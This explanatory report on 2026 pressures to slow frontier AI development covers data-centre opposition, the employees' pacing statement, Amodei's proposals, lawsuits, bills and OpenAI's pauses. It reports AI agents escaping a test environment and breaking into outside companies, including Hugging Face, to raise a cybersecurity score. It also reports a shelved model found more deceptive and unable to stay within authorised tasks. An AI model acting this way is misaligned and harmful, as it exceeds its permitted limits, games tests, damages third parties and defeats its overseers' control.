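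Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE would probably respond by spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across several sites, and was considering air defences and putting some facilities underground. The company leading the project said that work was progressing as planned. These plans are a bad sign for MAIM, which depends on countries leaving their most important AI projects fairly exposed. If the United States and China reacted to threats the same way, each would find the other's projects harder to watch and stop.

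## Which lawful pressures have changed what developers do?

Through planning rules, lawsuits and elections, American voters and local councils have held up far more data centres than Iranian drones have. Such pressure could slow AI development, move it elsewhere, attach conditions to it or only change what companies say. All of these have happened to some extent since 2025, though there is very little sign of slower progress at the frontier.

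### Blocked data centres and total capacity

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The group's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). A June article in Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

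TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, about half the first quarter's value but well above the 2025 average of $39 billion a quarter. For the third quarter, Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) gives a separate count by Relae of 16 stopped projects, twice the previous figure. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the planned investment stopped that quarter at about $64 billion.

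Data Center Watch's figures combine defeated projects with postponed ones, and it sells its detailed reports, so it has some interest in the opposition looking important. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database and that most of the others in trouble were just late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists limited electricity and shortages of grid equipment, along with local opposition, among the reasons Sightline expected 30–50% of the projects due in 2026 to miss their dates.

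The opposition has also won votes and changed laws. On 14 July, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, according to S&P Global (2026). Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by then, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Towns that hold such votes tend to have strong opposition already, so the results don't show how the whole country would vote.

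Total capacity kept growing anyway. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) reports the property company CBRE's figures for the main North American markets. Supply in the first half of 2026 was a record 10,903 megawatts (MW, the electrical power that data centres can draw), 33.7% higher than a year earlier. Another 7,481 MW was under construction, also a record. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the cancellations and moratoria but found that companies were still starting more and more projects.

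The opposition may still have had an effect. Data centres take years to plan and build, so most that opened in 2026 had their permits before the opposition became strong. If a council blocked a project in March 2026, the main effect might not appear in the capacity figures until 2028.

The main markets gained about 2,750 MW in a year. As a rough estimate, if opposition had delayed a tenth of that by a year, total capacity would have been about 275 MW (2.5%) lower, which is about a month of building at the recent rate. Blocking half of the new capacity would set growth back about six months, but the 2026 figures show no sign of an effect that large.

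It's harder to establish how many blocked projects moved elsewhere. In July, Quality Technology Services abandoned a 2,100-acre data centre near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges. If its customers rented space in another county instead, the residents got what they wanted without slowing the AI race. Record construction elsewhere suggests that this happens often, though the counts of cancellations don't show where the customers went.

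But a company that loses a site has little spare space to move to. Only 1.4% of the capacity in CBRE's main markets was empty, and customers had already leased about 80% of what was under construction. The company may have to store its chips for a while or build where electricity costs more. This shortage of space somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's view that AI development is limited by chips rather than by places to put them.

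Moving to another site could also become harder. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments, from Alaska to Florida, that restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one. Restrictions in a few dozen towns can only redirect construction, but if most states with enough power and land adopted them, they would begin to limit how much is built. Developers could then go abroad, although American officials would probably intervene before many left.

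Local opponents of data centres usually complain about electricity bills, water and pollution, and most aren't trying to stop the AI race. Companies can respond to these complaints without building less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for the electricity price increases their data centres cause, and says Anthropic has already pledged to do so. He regards the hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI, and if he's right, lower electricity bills won't end it.

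### A request for a brake

In the summer of 2026, workers inside the companies began asking for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

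A week later, employees of several frontier developers published the Pacing the Frontier statement. In it, they ask the US government to back an international project to create the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development at the frontier. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's help, rather than a pause.

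akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 names, including 267 anonymous ones:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The number of signatories passed 1,300 within a week, according to *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), a press release in which New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer backed them and called for mandatory rules. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, and they made up about a tenth of its workforce. Many of the people who run the research also signed, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

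The statement was only partly pressure on the companies, because managers and staff signed it together to ask the government to act. That makes it closer to lobbying than to an ordinary staff petition, which asks managers to change something. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

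The signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any developer from slowing down alone. They want a neutral body that could verify that all developers were slowing down together. This fits the models in which companies keep to a slower pace only if they can see what their rivals are doing. The argument that no developer can slow down alone is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down.

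On 12 September, Amodei went further and said that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6–12 months a group of such agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

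Amodei doesn't mean that companies should stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its own employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
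- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to verify compliance.

### How other leaders responded

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Pachocki had already written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Some employees thought their companies were doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

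The Trump administration was much less keen on a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

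The White House also took steps that autumn to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would give the two governments a little practice at sharing the kind of information a joint slowdown would require, though it can't limit how fast anyone develops AI. That is still more than one might have expected from the vague request in the July statement.

David Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the listing. A law that required everyone to adopt Anthropic's existing tests would force its competitors to change but require little of Anthropic.

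Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Evaluators would be at Anthropic by invitation, working beside people who might earn five times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

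The AI Daily Brief lists similar objections to the July statement, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits.

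The charge about lobbying is the most damaging because it concerns conduct. A developer that really wants binding limits on the whole industry has little reason to fight mandatory audits. Still, a company can sincerely want a rule that also helps it. In the five-firm contest, a rule that raised everyone's costs equally slowed the race without reducing anyone's expected profit, so self-interest alone isn't a reason to reject such a rule.

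### What Anthropic did about it

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei then proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

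Amodei also announced a small speed limit for Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

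In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considered the offer extremely small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

Häggström supposes reaching extremely dangerous capabilities might take six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to at most 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations.

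The six-week training delay probably matters more for now. It is nearly as long as the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic is taking a real commercial risk. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors expected the delay to cost little or were pleased about something else.

It's unclear how much of this was a response to outside pressure, since Amodei explains it by pointing to the technology and had wanted regulation for years. But he also describes pressure through the job market. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to say this, but employees could plausibly affect conduct this way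 because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

### What could courts and Congress compel?

Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These laws mainly require developers to disclose how they test their models and to report serious safety incidents. They add conditions to development but don't limit its speed. After the Hugging Face break-in, the sponsors of the three strongest state laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

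Two lawsuits followed in November. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

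In Congress, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows what the lawsuits and bills could add to existing rules:

| Pressure | What it could compel | Position in early December 2026 |
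|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | A halt to further development of the most advanced models at five companies | Filed 12 November |
| California's lawsuit | Perhaps penalties or stronger safeguards at OpenAI | Filed 16 November |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and blocked releases, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
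| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

So far, none of these has forced a developer to do anything. Only the nonprofits' lawsuit and the SAFE AI Act deal directly with the pace of development. The others mostly concern safeguards and releases, and a company that can't release a model may still use it to build the next one.

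The nonprofits' lawsuit is the most ambitious. A win would stop all the leading American developers at once, so none could take another's place, although Chinese developers could carry on. But the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that consumer-protection law allows a court to halt a whole field of research, which seems unlikely. They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. This is clever, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to keep quiet about the dangers.

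California's case probably has better prospects because it has a narrower target and a specific incident behind it. Even a settlement could influence other developers by showing them what the state considers inadequate. But lawsuits are slow, and so is legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. If the leading model kept changing every seven weeks, it would change about eleven times before the limits on capabilities could apply.

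### Protests, hunger strikes and boycotts

Employees had their clearest success in 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the work with other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

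Hunger strikes have achieved less. In September 2025, activists began hunger strikes outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. The London strikers wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that he would halt frontier development if the other developers did too. Four months later, Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support a pause on those terms. The strikers may have helped make this an ordinary question to ask an executive, but there is no evidence that they caused his answer, and neither company stopped its work.

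Boycotts can hurt a developer more because customers can switch easily. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms. Many people cancelled ChatGPT in protest, some through a campaign called QuitGPT, and a number of OpenAI employees also objected. Within days, OpenAI added wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans. The speed of the change suggests the reaction mattered, but it's impossible to separate the customers' influence from that of the staff and the press.

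That boycott added a condition to one contract, but it didn't reduce total AI use, because many people who left ChatGPT went to Claude. A boycott works by making a rival more attractive, so it can help change how a company behaves but does almost nothing to slow the industry as a whole.

### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed itself down twice in 2026. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in, the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", forced the company to pause its model training. Axios later described a narrower pause, in "parts of its frontier-model development". OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved, and restricted researchers' access to it.

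The pause can't have been very long or broad, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after disclosing the breach. But OpenAI then shelved the successor it had planned to release in October, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, who had signed the July statement, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

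Outside pressure seems to have played a fairly small part in either decision. No court or regulator is known to have ordered the July pause. OpenAI had its own reasons to find out why its agents had attacked another company, and it had already promised in its safety policy to pause development if a model crossed a "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts told Fortune that the break-in might have crossed that level, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

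Pressure may have had more influence on the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, METR had investigated it, and more than a thousand employees across the industry had signed the pacing statement. Another incident would have been very damaging to OpenAI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The public reaction to the break-in probably contributed to those requirements, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

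Rivals don't appear to have slowed down with OpenAI. Google rose to first place during the months when OpenAI was holding back its new model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and didn't announce its own training delay until three weeks later. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it, but the companies' release schedules show no sign of a shared pause.

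OpenAI didn't lose much by delaying GPT-6.2 Astra. When it released the model in November, it roughly tied with Anthropic at the top of Epoch AI's index. A leading developer can evidently hold back a model for a month or two and stay in the race, which weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. A year's delay would be a much harder test, because customers who will wait six weeks for a better model may not wait a year, during which the lead could change seven times.
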